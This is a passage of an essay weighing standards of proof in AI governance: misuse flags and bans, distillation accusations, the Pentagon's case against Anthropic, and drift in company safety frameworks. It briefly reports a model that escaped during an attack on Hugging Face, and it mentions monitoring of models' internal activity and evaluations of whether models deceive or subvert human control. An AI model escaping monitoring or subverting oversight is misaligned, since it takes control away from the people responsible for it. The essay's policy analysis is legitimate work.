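Reviewing appeals properly would not be very expensive. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 100 full-time staff.

### Ten innocent users for every guilty one

A very accurate detector can still accuse mostly innocent people. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and the detector flags 99 percent of malicious users and 0.1 percent of innocent ones. Among a million users, it would flag 99 of the 100 malicious users and about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent ones. That is about ten innocent users for each malicious one, so a flagged user has about a 9 percent chance of being malicious.

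A flag alone would justify a ban at the 99.9 percent standard only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent user in ten million. No company is likely to achieve that, but people can check the flags. Suppose a reviewer recognises 99 percent of the guilty and wrongly condemns 1 percent of the innocent. After the review, 98 guilty users and ten innocent ones remain under suspicion, so each is about 91 percent likely to be guilty, which is roughly Blackstone's standard. A second reviewer of the same quality would raise the figure to about 99.9 percent. This works only if the reviewers and the detector make their mistakes independently, and they might not, since a novelist writing a convincing poisoner could fool all three.

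A user's record also matters. If one in 20 previously warned users is malicious, a warned user flagged by the same detector is about 98 percent likely to be malicious, even without a reviewer. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic lists "repeated violations" among its grounds for a ban. But a security researcher whose honest work looks like hacking will set off the detector every week. Repeated flags prove little if they all have the same innocent cause, just as a hundred gorings on one bad day prove little about an ox.

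A flag that is 9 percent likely to be right can still justify action. By the cost formula, pausing the account for a day is worthwhile if letting a malicious user carry on for that day is more than about ten times as bad as interrupting an innocent one. That is surely true of a suspected attack on a hospital, but it may not be true of suspected spam.

### The charge against six Chinese companies

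Governments accuse companies of misuse too. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the most serious charges were against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the others were against Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

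According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted since late 2024 and how it had disguised its requests. The trade site CyberScoop describes systems that spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms.

According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but complained that the companies had used it to extract restricted abilities from other people's models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

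When the White House made a similar charge in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Reuters reported in November that, in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The embassy's reply sounds like a denial and the officials' more like a justification, but neither answered the September charges.

An American developer can tell from its logs that somebody sent it millions of suspicious requests. The logs are weaker evidence of who sent them, since the senders were hiding, and weaker still of what the senders did with the answers. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the requests were meant for distillation, a 95 percent chance that, if they were, a particular company sent them, and a 95 percent chance that, if it did, it trained a model on the results. The chance that the whole charge is true is then only 89 percent.

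The developers who hold the logs also compete with the accused. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). According to Just Security, Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, and Microsoft researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. Complaints from several companies are better evidence than a complaint from one, but all of these companies would benefit from limits on their Chinese rivals. If the agencies relied on the companies' data, the agencies' agreement with them adds less evidence than it seems to.

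Accusing six companies rather than one also makes it more likely that at least one of the accused is innocent. If the agencies were 95 percent sure of each company's guilt, and the cases were independent, that chance would be about 26 percent. Commandment 290's ban on combining testimony about different offences is a good guide here, because strong evidence against DeepSeek is not evidence against StepFun.

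The agencies also recommended that American companies subtly alter a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. This would make the stolen data less useful and, unlike a ban, would not warn the thief. But it is a bad measure to take on suspicion alone. A university laboratory running a large set of tests might also send thousands of similar requests. If the company wrongly suspected it, the laboratory would publish corrupted results and could not appeal, because it would not know it had been suspected. Slowing the requests or asking the customer to prove its identity would be fairer.

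### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The other government accusation was against an American developer, Anthropic. The company let the US military use Claude but prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and said the decision was final. The label is meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

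Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made the written case in a four-page memo dated one business day after the announcement. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited the company's contract demands, its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press and an occasion when one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. News reports linked that episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

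The memo did badly before Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had given undisputed evidence that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government stopped defending its main claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of the same kind, which left only its distrust of Anthropic.

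Lin also had reasons to doubt that the fear was genuine. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, though Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and that officials should have shown the company their evidence and let it reply before acting. She accepted that the government can act first in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money.

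The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a broader law from 2018, and a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington then upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion used a much lower standard than near-certainty, saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing military work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

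The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The law in the California case covers an "adversary" who might commit sabotage, while the 2018 law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that motive was irrelevant under the 2018 law, and was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions". Everyone agreed that Anthropic trains each version of Claude and that the Pentagon would need new versions. Once the judges had read the law so broadly, there was little left to prove, and even a 99.9 percent standard might not have protected the company, because the offence included what innocent people ordinarily do.

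Judge Karen Henderson similarly objected in her dissent that "manipulate" meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The same court had compared the harm from the two possible mistakes in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. Maimonides also compared two errors, but the judges reached the opposite conclusion because they thought wrongly suspending the designation would be worse than wrongly keeping it.

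Their comparison is reasonable if the question is whether the Pentagon has to keep using Claude. An army shouldn't have to prove anything to change suppliers, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. But the designation also barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and publicly labeled Anthropic a danger to the country. Hegseth had gone further in February, ordering military contractors to stop all business with the company, which the government later conceded he had no legal power to do. A four-page memo is thin evidence for the measures Lin struck down, which Anthropic estimated would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

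The Washington majority also excused the lack of a prior hearing, reasoning that the Pentagon had to move quickly and heard Anthropic's objections later. Hegseth rejected those objections on June 3, three months after signing the designation. But the Pentagon had given itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it surely had time to consider a written response from Anthropic first. An appeal to an official who has already called his decision final also offers little protection.

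On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

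### What suspicion can justify

A criminal conviction for misuse already requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the use of AI is no reason to lower that standard. A company that reports a user to the police should hand over the records and leave the verdict to a court.

A public accusation also needs a high standard of proof, since a correction rarely reaches everyone who heard the charge. Often a company doesn't have to name the culprit, because it can block the accounts and describe the method to other companies. If those companies need a name to protect themselves, it can share one privately. But a shared list of suspects could shut an innocent person out of every major AI service at once, so adding a name to it needs about as much proof as a public charge.

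Permanent bans require somewhat less proof. A person banned by one company can usually go to another, so about 91 percent certainty, Blackstone's standard, seems enough if there is a working appeal. Near-certainty would make more sense for a ban that applied at every company.

A company can act on much weaker evidence if it only looks more closely at an account, asks for identification or pauses access for a day or two. The user loses some time, as did the attacker whom Maimonides' judges jailed while they waited to see whether his victim would live. But a pause needs a deadline, because without one the company has in effect banned the user without having to justify it.

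One objection is that attackers will exploit any delay. A ban that takes a week won't stop someone who needs only an afternoon to rob a company. Pausing suspicious accounts at once solves much of this problem, but it also alerts the attacker, who can move to another account. The Chinese companies allegedly spread their requests so widely that no single account would have looked very suspicious. If investigators had to prove each account guilty separately, they might never catch such an operation. They should be free to combine evidence from several accounts, provided they can show that the accounts belong together.

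Lowering the standard for bans would do less against these attackers than it seems, because someone with hundreds of accounts is barely affected by losing one. An honest user may lose their only account. Pausing an account and then reviewing it carefully is kinder to honest users and reduces safety only slightly. In the example of a million users, one reviewer would restore the accounts of about 990 innocent people and one malicious user.

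## Whether a lowered standard keeps falling

Letting a company pause an account that is only 9 percent likely to be malicious is the kind of permission Maimonides distrusted. In his second argument, he predicts that once judges may act on strong probability, their standard will keep falling until they kill people "according to the imagination of the judge" (Sefaria translation). If he was right, setting a different standard of proof for each restriction is unsafe, however well the standards balance the harms of mistakes, because nobody will keep to them.

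### Fifty small steps

Suppose a court requires 99 percent certainty of guilt to execute someone, and each judge may set the standard up to one percentage point below the previous judge's. After fifty rulings the standard could be 49 percent, which would allow the court to execute people who are more likely innocent than guilty.

The first reductions in the standard matter most. Under the formula for weighing the two errors, a 99 percent standard implies that a wrongful execution is 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a 98 percent standard implies that it is 49 times as bad. The first judge to lower the standard by that one point would roughly halve the ratio, and hardly anyone would notice.

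In the model, judges compare each case with the latest ruling instead of the original law, they only ever lower the standard, each step is the same size, and nobody corrects them. Changing any one of these assumptions slows or stops the slide.

| Change to the model | Standard after fifty rulings |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Judges may go one point below the original law, not the latest ruling | 98% |
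| Each step is half the size of the one before | About 97% |
| A higher court restores 99% at every tenth ruling | 99%, and never below 90% |
| Each ruling is equally likely to go up or down a point, except that a court at 100% can only come down | About 94% on average |

Even unbiased judges lower the standard a little, because it starts so close to 100 percent that it has almost no room to rise. A standard of near-certainty falls a little for the same reason.

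Maimonides was right that probability has no natural stopping point between almost certain and barely likely. Age has none either, yet the voting age does not keep falling, because the law sets a specific number and anyone can check a birth certificate. A standard of proof is harder to hold in place because a judge's degree of certainty is much harder to check.

### When slides happen

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, asks when it makes sense to oppose a decision you like because it may lead other people to one you don't. In *Slippery Slope June*, part of a series reprinting the article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he stresses that one decision can make another more likely through many different mechanisms.

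Sometimes the first step makes the second easier. Volokh's leading example is gun registration, which would make later confiscation easier because the government would know who had guns. Similarly, a company that has built software to scan every conversation for signs of biological weapons can easily add another forbidden topic.

Judges may also defer to one another. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* observes that judges are somewhat reluctant to rely on their own moral or practical judgement, so they may adopt the reasoning behind past decisions that don't strictly bind them. The fifty-step model depends on something like this deference. A judge who learns that a respected colleague convicted at 98 percent has some reason to think 98 percent is enough.

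A compromise can also collapse because it is too hard to apply. American law does not protect obscene speech, but courts have found obscenity so hard to define that the Supreme Court once came within one vote of dropping the exception, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*. Dropping it would have led to fewer punishments. A court that couldn't tell 99 percent from 95 might likewise give up on probability and refuse to convict on conjecture at all, as Maimonides wanted.

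*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, which tries to fit slippery slope arguments into one framework, points out that actions in law and policy usually need a justification. It is therefore easier to slide from one decision to the next when the reason for the first also covers the second. A court that convicts someone because "he is very probably guilty" can give almost the same reason in a slightly weaker case. It can't do this with "two people saw him do it," because there is no such thing as slightly fewer than two witnesses.

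Maimonides' remedy therefore suits his argument well. But it prevents a court from convicting an obvious murderer whom nobody saw, and in his own system courts and kings could use emergency powers when they felt pressure to act.

### The judges who lost their discretion

Maimonides describes a time when courts raised their standard of proof. In chapter 24 of the laws of the Sanhedrin, part of his law code, he says that a judge in a money case may rule on what he firmly believes, even without clear proof. If a creditor produces a promissory note but somebody the judge trusts says that the debtor has already paid, the judge may refuse to enforce the note until the creditor swears an oath. The informant can even be a woman or a relative, whose formal testimony the court would not normally accept.

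The judge can also use what he knows about the people involved. For example, a man may claim that he left a valuable object with someone who has since died. The judge may take the object from the heirs and give it to the claimant if the claimant describes it precisely, was not a regular visitor to the house and could have afforded such a thing, and the judge is convinced that the dead man could not have afforded it.

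Maimonides then asks why the Torah requires two witnesses if a judge may rely on his own conviction. He answers that two witnesses oblige the judge to rule according to their testimony, whether or not he knows they are telling the truth.

This freedom ended after unfit courts multiplied. Maimonides includes among them courts whose judges were honest but not wise enough. Most Jewish courts agreed to require clear proof, so that no simpleton could decide a case by saying his heart trusted one side.

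The story supports only half of Maimonides' prediction about capital cases. Judges' discretion led to bad rulings, or at least the courts feared that it would. But the courts saw the problem and agreed on a stricter rule, so the standard didn't keep falling to the point where judges ruled by imagination.

His explanation also concerns the judges rather than the evidence. A wise judge could rule on a trusted person's word, but a foolish judge needed more, so the stricter standard made up for a lack of trust in judges. If that is what a high standard of proof is for, a community that can choose better judges, or check their work, can accept a lower one.

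Even under the stricter rule, a judge who believed an informant did not have to ignore him. He was supposed to delay and press the two sides to accept the testimony or compromise. If that failed, he could withdraw. A judge who suspected a fraud he could not prove had to withdraw and leave the case to someone without such doubts.

An AI company that judges its own model may have very wise experts, but people still have a reason to distrust its judgment because it has a conflict of interest.

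### Company rules since 2023

Standards of evidence for AI could fall in two ways. Companies and governments might restrict models on less and less evidence of danger, the equivalent of what Maimonides feared. Or companies might release models on less and less evidence of safety. The best record of such changes is in the companies' own safety frameworks. These usually describe how the company will update them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

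| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A positive case that a model is well short of a threshold, instead of a fixed list of tests | Stricter about proof, looser about method |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Manipulation dropped from the framework | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security rules for ASL-3 no longer cover sophisticated insiders | Looser |
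| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Manipulation added to the framework | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Some promises now depend on competitors, but regular public risk reports begin | Both |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Constant monitoring when its most capable models train with tools | Stricter |

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy that way. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, explains that such promises were partly meant to make companies build safeguards faster. A company that can't train its next model until the safeguards exist has a strong reason to build them.

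Some of Anthropic's smaller changes do look like a gradual lowering of its standard. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model. Its new policy lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. The reason was sensible, since rushed teams had been doing worse tests, but the change also relaxed a deadline the company had missed.

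The exemption for insiders took effect in May 2025, the same month Opus 4 became the first model to require those security rules. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect it. That is plausible, but Anthropic should expect suspicion for changing a rule just as it first had to obey it.

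The February 2026 rewrite was a much bigger step. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it. Tests had left the company in a "zone of ambiguity" about whether its models had passed the thresholds. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible".

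Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and lacks strong safeguards, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

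OpenAI had already moved in this direction. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Such clauses can be reasonable in a single case, if people can get the same help elsewhere. Over many cases, though, they recreate the fifty-step model. Each company measures itself against the latest release by anyone, so one careless company can lower the standard for all. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it still favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep.

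Not every apparent loosening was real. Fortune also reported that OpenAI, which had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk," would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with suitable precautions. This changed less than it appears, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the new version's requirements for reducing risks as stronger. OpenAI retreated more clearly when it dropped manipulation from the framework. It said it would address that danger through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models, while Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework five months later.

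The strictest changes followed the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring system, which checks a model's internal activity at every token the model writes. It adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

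OpenAI also acted before it was sure about Astra. On August 7 it decided, on preliminary evidence, that the model might have reached the Critical level in hacking, and it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. By August 18 it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks because of both Astra and the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1, after more tests, that the model was at the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, Astra would have gone 25 more days without the extra monitoring.

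A written framework also depends on the people who apply it. OpenAI's original version assigned a dedicated preparedness team to run evaluations and forecast risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

The changes have gone in both directions. Companies have mostly weakened their promises about future models as those models came closer and the promises became harder to keep. But they have mostly strengthened the safeguards on their existing models, such as filters and monitoring, often after something went wrong. Maimonides' model doesn't predict this, because it doesn't account for judges who are frightened by their own mistakes.

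### When doubt becomes routine

"Cannot rule out" has become a normal finding in assessments of biological risk from AI. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests the company could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either, and in such cases it added safeguards.

More AI models can end up with safeguards even if the standard of proof hasn't fallen. A rule-out standard requires safeguards unless danger can be ruled out, and more capable models leave more doubt. Similarly, a lifeguard who closes a beach whenever the waves pass two metres will close it more often in a stormy year.

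If the standard kept falling, the same amount of doubt would lead to heavier restrictions. So far, companies have mostly responded to doubt with filters, monitoring, better security and short pauses, none of which needs strong proof.

Anthropic responded less strictly to doubt about AI research than it had to doubt about biology. Its old policy had a threshold for models that could automate AI research. In February 2026 it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Similar doubt about Opus 4 in biology had led the company to apply the safeguards as though that model had crossed the biology threshold. With Opus 4.6 it kept to its finding and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The practical difference was small, because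 crossing the AI research threshold would mainly have required a similar report.

Anthropic has since changed the threshold itself. Under the current policy, one way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI. In July 2026 the company specified that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. For example, the threshold would not be crossed if AI doubled researchers' output but this only offset a halving of progress as they ran out of ideas. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, which is a fair aim, but the clarification makes the threshold harder to reach.

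Even if the standard falls no further, routine doubt makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it get other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case. A company can reasonably add a filter because it isn't sure a model is safe, but it's hard to ask a rival or a legislature to accept a heavy burden for the same reason.

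Governments have not moved steadily towards restricting AI on weaker evidence. New York removed the ban on unreasonable risk from its law before the law took effect, and Anthropic complained in February 2026 that safety had gained little traction in Washington. The American government did act on thin evidence twice that year, when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and when it ordered the company to cut off foreign users from two models. Both times, officials used broad powers suddenly rather than after a long series of cases with gradually weaker evidence, and in the second case they had no published standard of proof to lower. Maimonides' ban on conjecture did not bind the king, and a similar ban would not have stopped these officials.

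### Other ways to stop a slide

Requiring near-certainty does little to keep a standard from falling further, because nobody can tell whether a company is meeting the requirement. A company whose findings are right only 99 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 in a row right. An auditor would therefore need a perfect record of about 300 findings to be reasonably confident that the company was doing better than 99 percent, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it was doing better than 99.9 percent. AI companies make far fewer capability findings than that, and often never learn whether they were right. A company could slip from 99.9 percent to 99 percent without anyone noticing, including its own staff.

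Written thresholds are easier to check, since anyone who has a model's test score can see whether the company obeyed. But a fixed test may measure the wrong thing, which is partly why Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's board must approve changes, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect, with a log of what is different, so people can at least see each change. It would be better if a company could not loosen a rule for any model it had already begun to test. Under that restriction, Anthropic could have exempted insiders from its security rules for later models, but not for Opus 4.

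Expiry dates, such as those on the FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day orders, prevent a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by default. Permission to continue can expire too. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Requiring staff to rule out a breach so quickly works because a pause does much less harm than a break-in. An expiry date would be a bad idea for a biology filter, because the danger doesn't go away after 90 days.

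Appeals correct only some mistakes. Banned users appeal, and so do companies that have to withdraw a model, but nobody appeals when a company wrongly decides that its model is safe. Reviewers who hear only from the victims of false alarms may gradually demand more and more proof before any restriction, a slide in the direction Maimonides didn't worry about. Staff can help balance this by reporting missed dangers. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and updates its board on the reports every quarter.

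Graded measures give judges less reason to exaggerate weak evidence. A judge who can only hang a man or free him may overstate the evidence to avoid releasing a likely murderer, but has less need to if he can hold the man for a week. The risk is that a light measure can make a heavier one easier to impose, as in Volokh's example of gun registration. Each measure therefore needs its own written standard of proof, so that nobody can cite a filter justified by a 1 percent chance of danger as a precedent for a permanent ban.

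Outside evaluators most directly address distrust of the judge. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' reports.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. That could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on what the company does, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Nobody can learn this by testing the model alone.

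OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether evaluations can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation.

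Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the arrangement doesn't meet the promise Altman made only two months earlier. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

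Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This helps keep the standard from falling further, because people will be able to compare the terms if OpenAI allows less access next time.

Evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to be gentle with it. Anthropic's policy on outside review of its risk reports is meant to limit this pressure. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on work for it and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, must approve the choice of reviewers. But the policy requires a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

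The larger limitation is that these evaluators can report a lowered standard but can't restore it. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had released a model on weaker evidence of safety than before, but Anthropic could keep selling the model. A law could give such warnings more force by requiring a short pause whenever an evaluator with full access objected, and a quick hearing at which a judge would decide whether to extend the pause.
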